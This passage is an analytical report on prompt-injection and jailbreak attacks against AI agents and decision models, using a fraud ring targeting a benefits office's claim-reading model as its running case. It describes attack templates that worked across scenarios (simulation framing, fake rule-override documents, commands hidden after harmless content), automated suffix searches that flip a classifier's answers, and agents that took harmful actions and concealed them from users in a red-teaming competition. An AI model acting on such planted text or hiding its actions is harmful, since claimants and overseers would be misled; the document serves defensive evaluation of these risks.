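An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which a program checked, and its reply to the user hid what had happened, which a language model judged. A ring that wants the benefits office to approve a false claim doesn't need the model to write a reassuring message afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the concealment test, which gives the published success rate of 8.5 per cent. For Opus 4.5, only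 about 24 per cent of harmful actions passed the concealment test, so its published 0.5 per cent implies a harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. If we count all harmful actions, concealed or not, which is the measure that matters for an automated decision, Gemini's failure rate is about double the published one and Opus's is about four times the published one.

### How to read the transfer matrix

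After the competition, the organisers removed duplicates and selected 2,679 successful attacks, with no more than nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two that had not taken part, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Four models could not read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not rely on screenshots.

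The results form a matrix. Each row represents a model that attacks succeeded against in the competition, and each column represents a model on which the organisers retried those attacks. Each cell gives the share of the row's attacks that worked on the column's model. A row therefore shows how well attacks on one model transfer to the others, and a column shows how vulnerable one model is to attacks found on the others. The diagonal shows how often attacks work again on the model they originally succeeded against.

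| Model the attacks beat in the competition | Attacks rerun | Worked on Claude Opus 4.5 (per cent) | Worked on the other models (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50 or more (a repeat on the same model) | 44–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10 | 12–69 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 109, 163, 182 | 1–5 | above 10 on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on weaker models |

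If the ring has a document that beat Claude Opus 4.5 (top row), it can send the same document to any of the other models and expect it to work about half the time or better. A document that beat Qwen3 VL (bottom row), an open-weight model from Alibaba, should do well against other weak models and fail against Opus. The transfer rate is at least 44 per cent from Opus to Qwen and zero from Qwen to Opus. A single rate for the pair would hide this difference.

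The diagonal shows how often attacks worked again on the model they had already beaten. Many failed the second time, because a model's answers vary from run to run, though at least half of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on them again. The top row's success rates of 44 to 81 per cent on other models are therefore about as high as the attacks could reach anywhere, and the attacks may have worked more reliably on some of those models than on Opus itself.

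The averages for whole columns need more caution. Attacks that had beaten at least one model worked on Qwen3 VL 53 per cent of the time, on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51 per cent, on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent and on Opus 4.5 only 2.5 per cent. These averages mostly measure how well attacks on weaker models transfer, because seven weaker models from outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families supplied 70 per cent of the attacks, and Opus less than 2 per cent. The Opus average also includes repeats of attacks that had already beaten Opus. These made up at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against it, so attacks from all the other models together worked on it less than 2 per cent of the time.

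Opus's 44 attacks are a small sample from at most 13 scenarios, and the low end of its range, 44 per cent, is based on about 19 successes. A repeat could easily shift the exact figures by ten points or more, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too wide for such a shift to close.

### Why attacks carried over in one direction

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and contributed to the analysis. The 2025 challenge had shown the same tendency. The organisers of the Arena suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training must exploit something basic in how models follow instructions, while weak models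 are also vulnerable to simple tricks that stronger ones have learned to ignore.

The matrix would look much the same if attacks differed in strength, models differed in how strong an attack it took to beat them, and chance decided some cases. An attack strong enough to beat Opus would then usually beat Qwen too, even if the two models had no particular flaw in common. The matrix can't easily distinguish this simpler explanation from shared flaws. The difference matters little to the office, because under either explanation a document that gets past its best model will probably get past the others.

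A third possible explanation is that contestants carried methods from one model to the next. Many presumably did, since the number of successes against several models rose sharply once someone had found a good template. If someone refined an attack on easy models before getting it past Opus, that "Opus attack" would already work on other models, which would raise the figures in the top row. This would not explain the zero in the Qwen row, because contestants had good reason to try their Qwen attacks on Opus too, and any that worked would have counted.

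Models from the same developer did not consistently share weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model whose attacks transferred to Opus more than 10 per cent of the time, which fits the 2025 finding that one developer's models share weaknesses. But attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same developer and was almost as robust as Sonnet in the competition, transferred to Opus less than 10 per cent of the time. Failure rates also fell between versions of Gemini, from 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the same set of attacks.

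One-way transfer of this kind makes ρ misleadingly low, as happens with any two models of very unequal strength. Suppose the chance that a document beats Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro equals each model's competition rate, 0.5 and 8.5 per cent respectively. If between 44 and 81 per cent of the documents that beat Opus also beat Gemini, ρ is only 0.09 to 0.18, which looks close to independence, but the highest value possible for this pair is 0.23. An attacker would need about 200 tries on average to beat Opus alone. Requiring Gemini's approval as well would raise that to between 250 and 450, against about 2,350 if the failures were independent. These figures are rough, because contestants sent different attempts to the two models.

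The attacks that work best on open models are therefore a poor guide to which attacks threaten the strongest closed model. In 2023, attackers could develop a suffix on a free model and use it against a commercial chatbot. In the Arena, practising on Qwen did not help attackers break Opus, and the organisers published 95 of the Qwen attacks because none had worked on any closed model. To beat the strongest model, an attacker has to practise on it or on one nearly as robust, which costs more and leaves a record with the company that runs it.

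### Templates that worked in many scenarios

Most successful attacks suited one scenario and one model, but a few families of near-identical text worked widely. To find them, the organisers converted every successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. They found five.

The largest group contained 63 submissions, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Each submission presented the exchange as a simulation and the planted instructions as its controls, so the model gave them more authority than it should give ordinary text. An attacker could move the attack to a new scenario by changing a few words. Other groups used formal documents that claimed to replace the model's rules, decorative formatting that made the instructions look official, or invented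 settings for the model's values. Each of these groups covered five to eight scenarios.

The remaining group most resembles a benefits claim. Its texts opened with harmless content, such as a job application, and put the commands later. It covered only three scenarios but worked on nine models. Nine people contributed to it, whereas one person wrote all the attacks in each of the other four groups. A technique that nine people reach separately is probably easy to find, although they may all have known it already.

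When someone found a template that worked widely, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply. The 2025 challenge produced similar templates. One, with a slot for the forbidden task, worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 per cent on each of Llama 3.3 70B and a model from Cohere.

The largest group did not cover four of the 13 models, so a unanimity rule that included one of those four might have stopped it. Success depended more on the model than on the technique. When the organisers sorted all attempts into 27 strategies, the best succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time and the worst 1.6 per cent, a ratio of less than three to one. The ratio between the best and worst models was 17 to one.

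### Why these are not field rates

The organisers call the rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, because they gave attackers unusual help. Neither 0.5 nor 8.5 per cent should therefore be read as the chance that a fraudulent claim gets through. Contestants could see the whole conversation, including the action the agent was supposed to take, and could try again at once, whereas a real claimant sees none of the office's instructions and gets back a decision letter at most. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that some run in front of their models, and turned reasoning off by default.

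It is uncertain how much the missing information protects the office. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an email assistant, could not read the model's replies but still found attacks that worked. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) concluded that seeing the output is not always necessary. The grand prize winner wished he could have seen it, and pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account. A fraud ring could similarly buy access to the model it believes the office uses and test its attacks there.

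Willison (2026) described a live test with a contrasting result. Fernando Irarrázaval put a secret in the files of an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and invited people to extract it by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. A success rate of 0.5 per cent would have produced about 30 leaks. The assistant had explicit rules against this kind of attack, and the contestants could not see how it reacted. But Irarrázaval tested only one goal in one setting. Contestants also never beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the Arena's 37 scenarios, so one target's resistance is weak evidence about the others.

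In other respects the published rates are too low for the office's purposes. They average over every attempt, including the clumsy ones, although the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. A ring with a working template would do far better than the average. The rates also exclude attacks that failed the concealment condition, even though some of these would succeed completely against a claim reader. The chance of at least one success also rises with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Its failure rate per attempt was nine times its rate in the Arena because the benchmark contained only strong attacks.

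Those three figures also show how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. If each try were independent, a rate of 4.7 per cent would give 38 per cent after ten tries and 99 per cent after a hundred. The actual figures are lower, and far lower after a hundred tries. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly at all in others, so further tries are partly wasted on the hard ones. The average number of tries per success is a fair guide when tries are independent, but here it will be too pessimistic about some kinds of claim and too optimistic about others.

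In the reruns, the organisers ran each attack only once on each model, so chance affects every cell of the matrix. They also replayed fixed texts. An attacker whose document fails on the second model will rewrite it, and the matrix does not measure how quickly a rewritten version would succeed.

### Later rounds and newer models

The Arena's organisers promised quarterly updates. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists posts up to 17 August 2026 and has no account of a further round, but one evidently took place. In July 2026, Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 5 included results on a benchmark dated to the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic noted that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were not comparable, because that model had been in the competition that supplied the attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not among the Arena's 13 models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark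 has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. It replaced the benchmark from the 2025 challenge, on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score.

Anthropic's warning about Gemini implies that the other models had not been in the competition. If so, those models' results measure transfer, since people found the attacks on earlier or different models.

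| Model | Developer | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9 |

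Old attacks still work on new models from other developers, but much less well on the newest Claude models. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate varies by a factor of more than two among OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, so an agency that moved to a cheaper version could double its exposure without changing supplier.

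Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its own models performed best. It may also have had an advantage in preparation, because after the Arena the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and contestants had attacked three of Anthropic's. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026), an independent security expert, accepted the improvement but held that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, and that only blocking it "in specific cases" has improved.

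Anthropic's other tests used an automated attacker that adapts. In the tests on coding agents, Gray Swan's tool learned on earlier models and then attacked the newer ones in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Opus 4.8 was 7 per cent, compared with only 0.5 per cent on the fixed benchmark. Adding a layer that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it cut the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18 per cent, with successes in 4 scenarios.

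Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. It argues that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they face, and that repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. The benefits office can rely on the first point more than on the second, because the ring can spread its attempts over many claims. Each failed document may then look like an ordinary doubtful application unless the office compares them.

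The order of the models also changed with the task. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but better in the coding tests. Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5 on the benchmark. When the agent used a web browser, however, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off failed in 29.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.9 per cent for Sonnet 5. None of these tests involved claims handling, and a panel's value depends heavily on its strongest member, so an office would have to test the models on its own claim forms and payslips to find out which is strongest.

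## Why models from different developers fail on the same inputs

Attacks in the Arena's transfer matrix may have transferred because models share flaws or because some attacks are strong enough to beat almost any model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found evidence for both explanations. In their tests on open-weight models, an attack was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the source model, and if the source and target represented ordinary text in similar ways.

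### How alike two models are

One study tested 20 models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters from three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The attacks came from an existing benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). An attack's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest, because an attacker needs only one good answer.

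While processing a prompt, a model turns it into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it treats as alike get similar lists. Two models' lists can't be compared directly, because they differ in length and the same position means different things in each. Angell and colleagues therefore gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts, took the lists from about four-fifths of the way through its layers, and found each prompt's neighbours, the 100 prompts with the most similar lists. They measured the similarity of two models as the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one.

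Suppose there are only four prompts, which ask how to boil an egg, bake bread, write a cover letter and write a poem, and each model links each prompt to its single nearest neighbour. The first model links the egg and bread prompts to each other and the letter and poem prompts to each other, which makes four links. The second model has the same links, except that it links the letter prompt to the bread prompt. The two models share three of the five different links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

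With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours per prompt, two models that arranged the prompts at random would score about 0.005. The researchers rarely saw a score above 0.5, the level at which two models share on average about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. They used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse harmful ones.

For each pair of models, they then measured how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their transfer score is the probability that an attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. No highly similar pair had a low transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. A government could use the similarity measure to reject a pair of models as too alike, but low similarity would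 not show that attacks don't transfer between them.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about a particular pair of models. The researchers averaged the transfer score over both directions, which would hide one-way transfer of the kind seen between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL. The averaging also leaves only 190 different results among the 380 ordered pairs. The score measures ranking and is a poor guide to success rates, so a target that almost always refuses could still score highly if its few failures were on the attacks that were strongest on the source. The link with similarity was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of their 15 pairs match one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another.

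Models in one family also share training data, design and safety methods, so a correlation cannot show which of these makes an attack transfer. The team therefore ran an experiment in which they varied the similarity directly.

### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two different families, and trained the student only on the teacher's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs. Between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59.

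After this training, attacks that worked on the student worked better on the teacher. This was true of both the benchmark's attacks and new suffixes that the team built on the student. The training must have caused the change, because the team compared the same student before and after. It is less certain that this happened because the two models' representations became more similar. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. The researchers suggest that measuring similarity at one layer misses part of what changes. The student may also have acquired other traits from the teacher that have little to do with how it represents prompts.

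Developers sometimes train on a competitor's outputs because it is a cheap way to catch up. The 2023 suffixes built on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked far better against GPT-3.5 than against Claude 2. Claude 2 may simply have been harder to attack, but the distillation experiment also suggests that attacks transfer better when one model has learned from another. If the benefits office buys a leading model and a cheaper one trained on its answers, it gets less diversity than it might expect from two developers. The fraud ring can also practise on the cheaper model before attacking the leading one. The first developer would have trouble noticing that a competitor was training on its model's outputs, because requests for harmless answers don't look like attacks.

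The experiment tested transfer only from student to teacher, so it does not show whether attacks found on a teacher would work better on its student. The largest teacher had 27 billion parameters, and none of the models was a closed commercial one.

### Why some suffixes transfer and many do not

The explanation for suffixes is more specific and starts with how models refuse. Researchers can average a model's activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones to get what is called the refusal direction. In several open models, adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

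Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether suffixes work by moving a model away from its internal refusal direction. On each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, for 990,000 trials per model. The further a suffix pushed the model from refusal, the more often it worked on questions it wasn't built for. When they considered this push together with two other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between two questions had little effect on whether a suffix built for one worked on the other.

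Most of that evidence is about transfer between questions on one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, a small Llama 3.2 and a small Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from the Llama model, which was harder to break, often worked on Qwen, but suffixes from Qwen seldom worked on Llama. The push away from refusal predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains transfer between different developers' models.

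Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing for lack of ability, and found that each had its own direction. Pushing along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) argues that many attacks fail to transfer because they overfit the model they were tuned on. Lin estimated how much each part of an input affects the intent a model infers. A well-trained model gives most weight to the words that reveal a harmful purpose, and an attack adds text that draws weight away from them. In one worked example, an added suffix took 63 per cent of the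 weight on the source model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 35 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter version. For a written jailbreak, the share fell from 54 to 24 per cent, so the larger model could again attend to the words that revealed the harmful purpose.

This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger attacks transfer better, but much of the conflict disappears when we consider how the attacks were made. Nobody had tuned the benchmark attacks to any of the 20 models, so an attack that was strong on one of them was probably strong in general. Lin studied attacks that a search had fitted to a single model, and their strength on that model may come from the fitting. *JailBound* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested two sets of prompts, both found by searching on one Qwen model, on other models. Across four Llama models and four smaller Qwen models, the set from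 the most aggressive search worked about 31 per cent of the time and the other about 45 per cent. The average was 41 per cent on the Qwen models and 35 per cent on the Llama models, so model family made a modest difference, and the paper does not claim that it caused the transfer. Transfer rates were lowest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks written directly as numbers and fed into a model in place of words. These attacks did not work on other language models, even those that use lists of numbers of the same length, so what models share is not the internal numbers themselves. This fits a measure based on neighbours, because two models can group prompts in the same way while using quite different numbers. A claimant can submit only text and images, which each model translates into its own numbers, so this difference does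 not protect the office.

Even closely related models do not fail on exactly the same inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) looked for prompts that worked at least nine times in ten. Of 3,212 prompts, only 151, or 4.7 per cent, were that reliable on all twelve models it compared. When identically trained models differed, the prompt usually fell just above the nine-in-ten threshold on one model and just below it on the other. Using a different base model (the model a developer starts from before further training) reduced the carry-over of reliable jailbreaks the most. Also changing the training data reduced it by only another 0.022. An agency comparing two products would therefore learn more from asking which base model each started from than from asking how the vendor customised it.

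### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree by being right. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

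When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate. On the Stanford questions, this happened about 60 per cent of the time for a pair of average accuracy, and the team's regression implies about 74 per cent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. A government that buys the best model from each of several developers may therefore end up with models that make the same mistakes.

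Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, so they differed on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. One would expect agreement this close if they were a single model under two names, or if one were built on the other, but the answers alone can't prove it.

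The 60 per cent figure probably overstates how much models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so good models that miss a hard question may all choose the same nearly correct option. In a few cases, the models may be right and the answer key wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a pair's agreement with how strongly the other models favour one wrong option on each question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found another source of false similarity. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model.

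Models also make correlated errors on tasks without lettered answer choices. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five developers score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the scores with human ratings. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which was not significantly higher between models from the same developer. The team then simulated 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for every firm, but the result still suggests that different models rank the same people low.

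The opposite error would be for different models to rank the same fraudulent documents high and approve the false claims. Résumé screening is the closest of these tests to the benefits office's work, because in both, a model reads a document and judges whether a person qualifies. In a further simulation, firms hired the best-rated applicants most often when each used the latest model from a different developer, although those models were more correlated than a random selection. Accuracy mattered more than diversity in this simulation, but no applicant was trying to deceive the model.

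These correlations limit how much a vote can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

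Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different providers as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-failure formula gives a similar ratio, 7.4, for two judges with this correlation that each err 8 per cent of the time. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

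### A behavioural map of 82 models

If a developer's name is a poor guide to how a model fails, an agency could test the model's behaviour instead. Helm, Liu and Yang did this for 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). They sent the models the same prompts, converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed models close together when their average answers were similar. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on closed commercial models.

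They tested the map by using it to choose defences. Each defence was an example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They found the best example for each of 23 models and then tried it on others. For 30 models, they could compare borrowing a defence from the nearest model on the map with borrowing one from a model by the same provider. Borrowing from the nearest model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 points for the same provider. Choosing a model by the same provider did no better than choosing one at random.

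The advantage of the map was smaller under a stricter judge, 22.1 points against 21.2. The defence also reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by the models the team had optimised it for, from 73 to 41 per cent, or from 68 to 47 per cent under the stricter judge. If a benefits office used it on its chat assistant, the assistant would refuse to answer many honest claimants.

The map had three loose groups. The largest held 67 of the 82 models and spanned most providers. The second held 12, mostly reasoning-style models and small to mid-sized open ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini and models from Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The third consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Inflection and Z.ai's GLM-5. Attacks rarely succeeded against these three. Filters around the models may partly explain this group, since most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals were brief content-filter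 blocks. The groups overlap considerably, but a buyer who picked three providers at random from this list would probably get three models from the largest group.

Harmless prompts were about as useful for locating models on the map as a typical category of harmful prompts. An agency could therefore place a candidate model without sending it anything dangerous, if it had other models' answers and attack results for comparison. Helm and colleagues showed that neighbours on the map benefit from the same defence, which is indirect evidence that they have similar weaknesses. They did not test whether attacks transfer more often between neighbours.

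### Are shared mistakes and attack transfer the same thing?

The strongest evidence for a link comes from harmless prompts and answers. Two models that place harmless prompts near the same neighbours are open to the same jailbreaks. Training on harmless answers makes attacks transfer better, and a model's answers to harmless prompts help predict how easily it will break. We would not expect these results if jailbreaks exploited only gaps in each developer's safety training.

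Other evidence separates shared mistakes on ordinary inputs from shared vulnerability to attacks. More accurate models share more of their ordinary mistakes, yet the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the models least often beaten by transferred attacks, and in Gray Swan's competitions a model's ability was only weakly related to its resistance. No single study settles the matter, because Kim and colleagues did not test attacks and Angell and colleagues did not test ordinary mistakes. One explanation that fits both sets of results is that models from different developers are becoming more alike in how they process text, while their safety training still differs greatly in quality. Two models could then misjudge the same payslip even though a jailbreak works on only one of them.

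If that reading is right, the correlation between models' failures when they decide claims may be closer to the 0.56 found among judges than to the 0.18 estimated from the jailbreak poems. The refusal account explains how an attacker gets a chat assistant to say something it shouldn't. A forged payslip contains no request that the model has learned to refuse, so the attacker has no refusal to suppress, and the forgery's success depends on how the model reads evidence. At a correlation of 0.56, an attacker would need about 17 tries to beat two models, instead of the 38 estimated from the poems. The 0.56 is only a rough guide, because the judges were comparing other models' answers, not looking for fraud.

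Attackers choose their inputs, so they can make two models fail together more often than ordinary users would. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 5 per cent of past doubtful claims, and both wrongly approve the same 2 per cent. About 2 per cent of ordinary doubtful claims would then pass both models. A fraud ring that worked out what those claims had in common would send only similar ones, and most of its documents might pass both models.

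The office could still learn something by running old claims with known outcomes through both vendors' models and comparing which ones each model wrongly approved. If the models agreed almost every time, as Text Unicorn and Palmyra did, the office would know it was paying twice for much the same judgement. Little agreement would be a better sign, but it would not show much about how the models handle attacks, because few of the old claims would contain documents written to fool a language model.

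## Text planted in documents to change a decision

A fraud ring targeting the model that reads claims for the benefits office wants an approval. Approving claims is part of the model's normal job, so the ring has no refusal to get past. A model that approves a false claim has misjudged a document without breaking a safety rule. Safety training may help a model ignore a command planted in a payslip, but it gives the model no reason to doubt a convincing payslip that contains no command.

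The NIST taxonomy classifies this kind of attack as evasion. Some of the most direct evidence about it comes from models that only make decisions. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe announced in September 2026. A programmer gives Jev a question with a fixed set of answers and, in a separate field, the content to judge. Jev returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. It takes about 0.3 seconds and costs about four cents per million input tokens, so an office could afford to screen every claim with it. Because the answers are fixed, the office's software can always use the reply, but the reply may still be wrong.

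### What an automated search found on Jev

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tested common prompt injections on Jev, whose task was to classify whether an email mentioned a machine learning course. They added instructions to give the wrong answer, instructions to disregard earlier instructions, or imitations of Jev's own output. They compared each altered email with the original and with versions containing harmless additions. In 10,240 paired tests, no injection changed a correct answer. Five of these strategies also failed on 11 other sets of documents, including news articles, patents, court decisions and records of AI agents' actions.

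The researchers then had a program search for a suffix, using only the probabilities that Jev returned. They limited each suffix to 32 tokens and banned any word that named the subject of the question, so that the correct answer would stay the same. On nine of the document sets, a separate search for each document changed 58 of 180 (32 per cent) confident, correct answers. A search of 2,000 queries on one email took about two minutes and cost about 10 cents.

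A ring with thousands of claims would prefer one suffix that works on all of them. For each of the nine sets, the program searched for a suffix using ten documents, and the researchers then attached it to documents the search had not used. The suffixes changed 114 of 264 correct answers (43 per cent), while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10 per cent on news articles and research abstracts to 67 per cent on patents. A full search takes up to 50,000 queries, which would cost about $2.50 at the price for emails. After that, the ring could attack each new document without querying Jev.

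The researchers also told Jev, in the programmer's own question, to treat the content as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. This did not weaken the effect of five of the nine suffixes, probably in part because none of the suffixes was a command. The suffixes depended on their exact wording. When the researchers changed the words or their order, no variant changed more than 4 per cent of the answers, which suggests that rewording documents before the model reads them might disable such a suffix.

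In the yes-or-no tasks, the searches always changed Jev's answer from a correct "yes" to "no". That would help a ring if the office asked Jev whether a claim showed signs of fraud. If the office asked whether the claimant qualified, the ring would need to change the answer from "no" to "yes", and these results don't show how easy that would be.

### One suffix on several tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried each suffix on the other eight document sets, where Jev had to answer a different question. A suffix found on full-length research papers, with a question about computer science, changed 90 to 100 per cent of the answers in each of five other sets. In one of those sets, the question was whether a news article was about sport, and in another, whether a patent was about chemistry or metallurgy.

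This was the best case, and across all 72 combinations of suffix and new task, the average rate was 18 per cent, with 51 of them below 20 per cent. But an attacker can try several suffixes and keep the best. The suffix the program found on news articles changed only 10 per cent of the answers about news, while the one from research papers changed at least 90 per cent. An agency that tested its system only with suffixes found on its own documents could badly underestimate the danger.

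These results show transfer across tasks but not between developers, because one model, Jev, answered every question. They still matter to a government, because the same suffix could work against two agencies that use Jev, even if one screens benefit claims and the other sorts patents. It could also work against two vendors' products built on Jev.

### The same text on other developers' decision models

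Other developers released open decision models within weeks of Jev, and two of the studies that Liu and colleagues cite test whether attacks carry over to them. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 12 kinds of edit to try to mislead Jev on 862 questions. Language models removed edits that changed the correct answer, which left 5,586. These reversed 46.3 per cent of Jev's correct decisions. When the researchers sent Jev unaltered questions again, only 0.17 per cent of its answers were wrong. They also sent the same edits, without further tuning, to eight open models, where the edits reversed 34.0 to 51.7 per cent.

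The type of edit mattered more than the model. Changing spelling, wording and sentence structure together reversed 13 per cent of Jev's decisions and 6 to 12 per cent of the open models'. Adding a plausible but invalid argument for the wrong answer reversed 77 per cent of Jev's decisions and 55 to 96 per cent of the open models'. The argument worked better than a direct command to ignore the task on six of those eight models. A filter for planted commands would not catch such an argument.

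*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found weaker transfer, mainly because its edits changed existing text more than they added arguments. At least one edit led Jev to a wrong answer on 36.6 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. The same edits succeeded on 12.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions for five other models. Lan and colleagues counted an edit only if two outside language models could still find the correct answer in the altered text. Without that check, the rates would have been 69.7 per cent for Jev and 38.9 to 51.9 per cent for the others, so many of the edits that appeared to succeed may have damaged the evidence instead of fooling the model.

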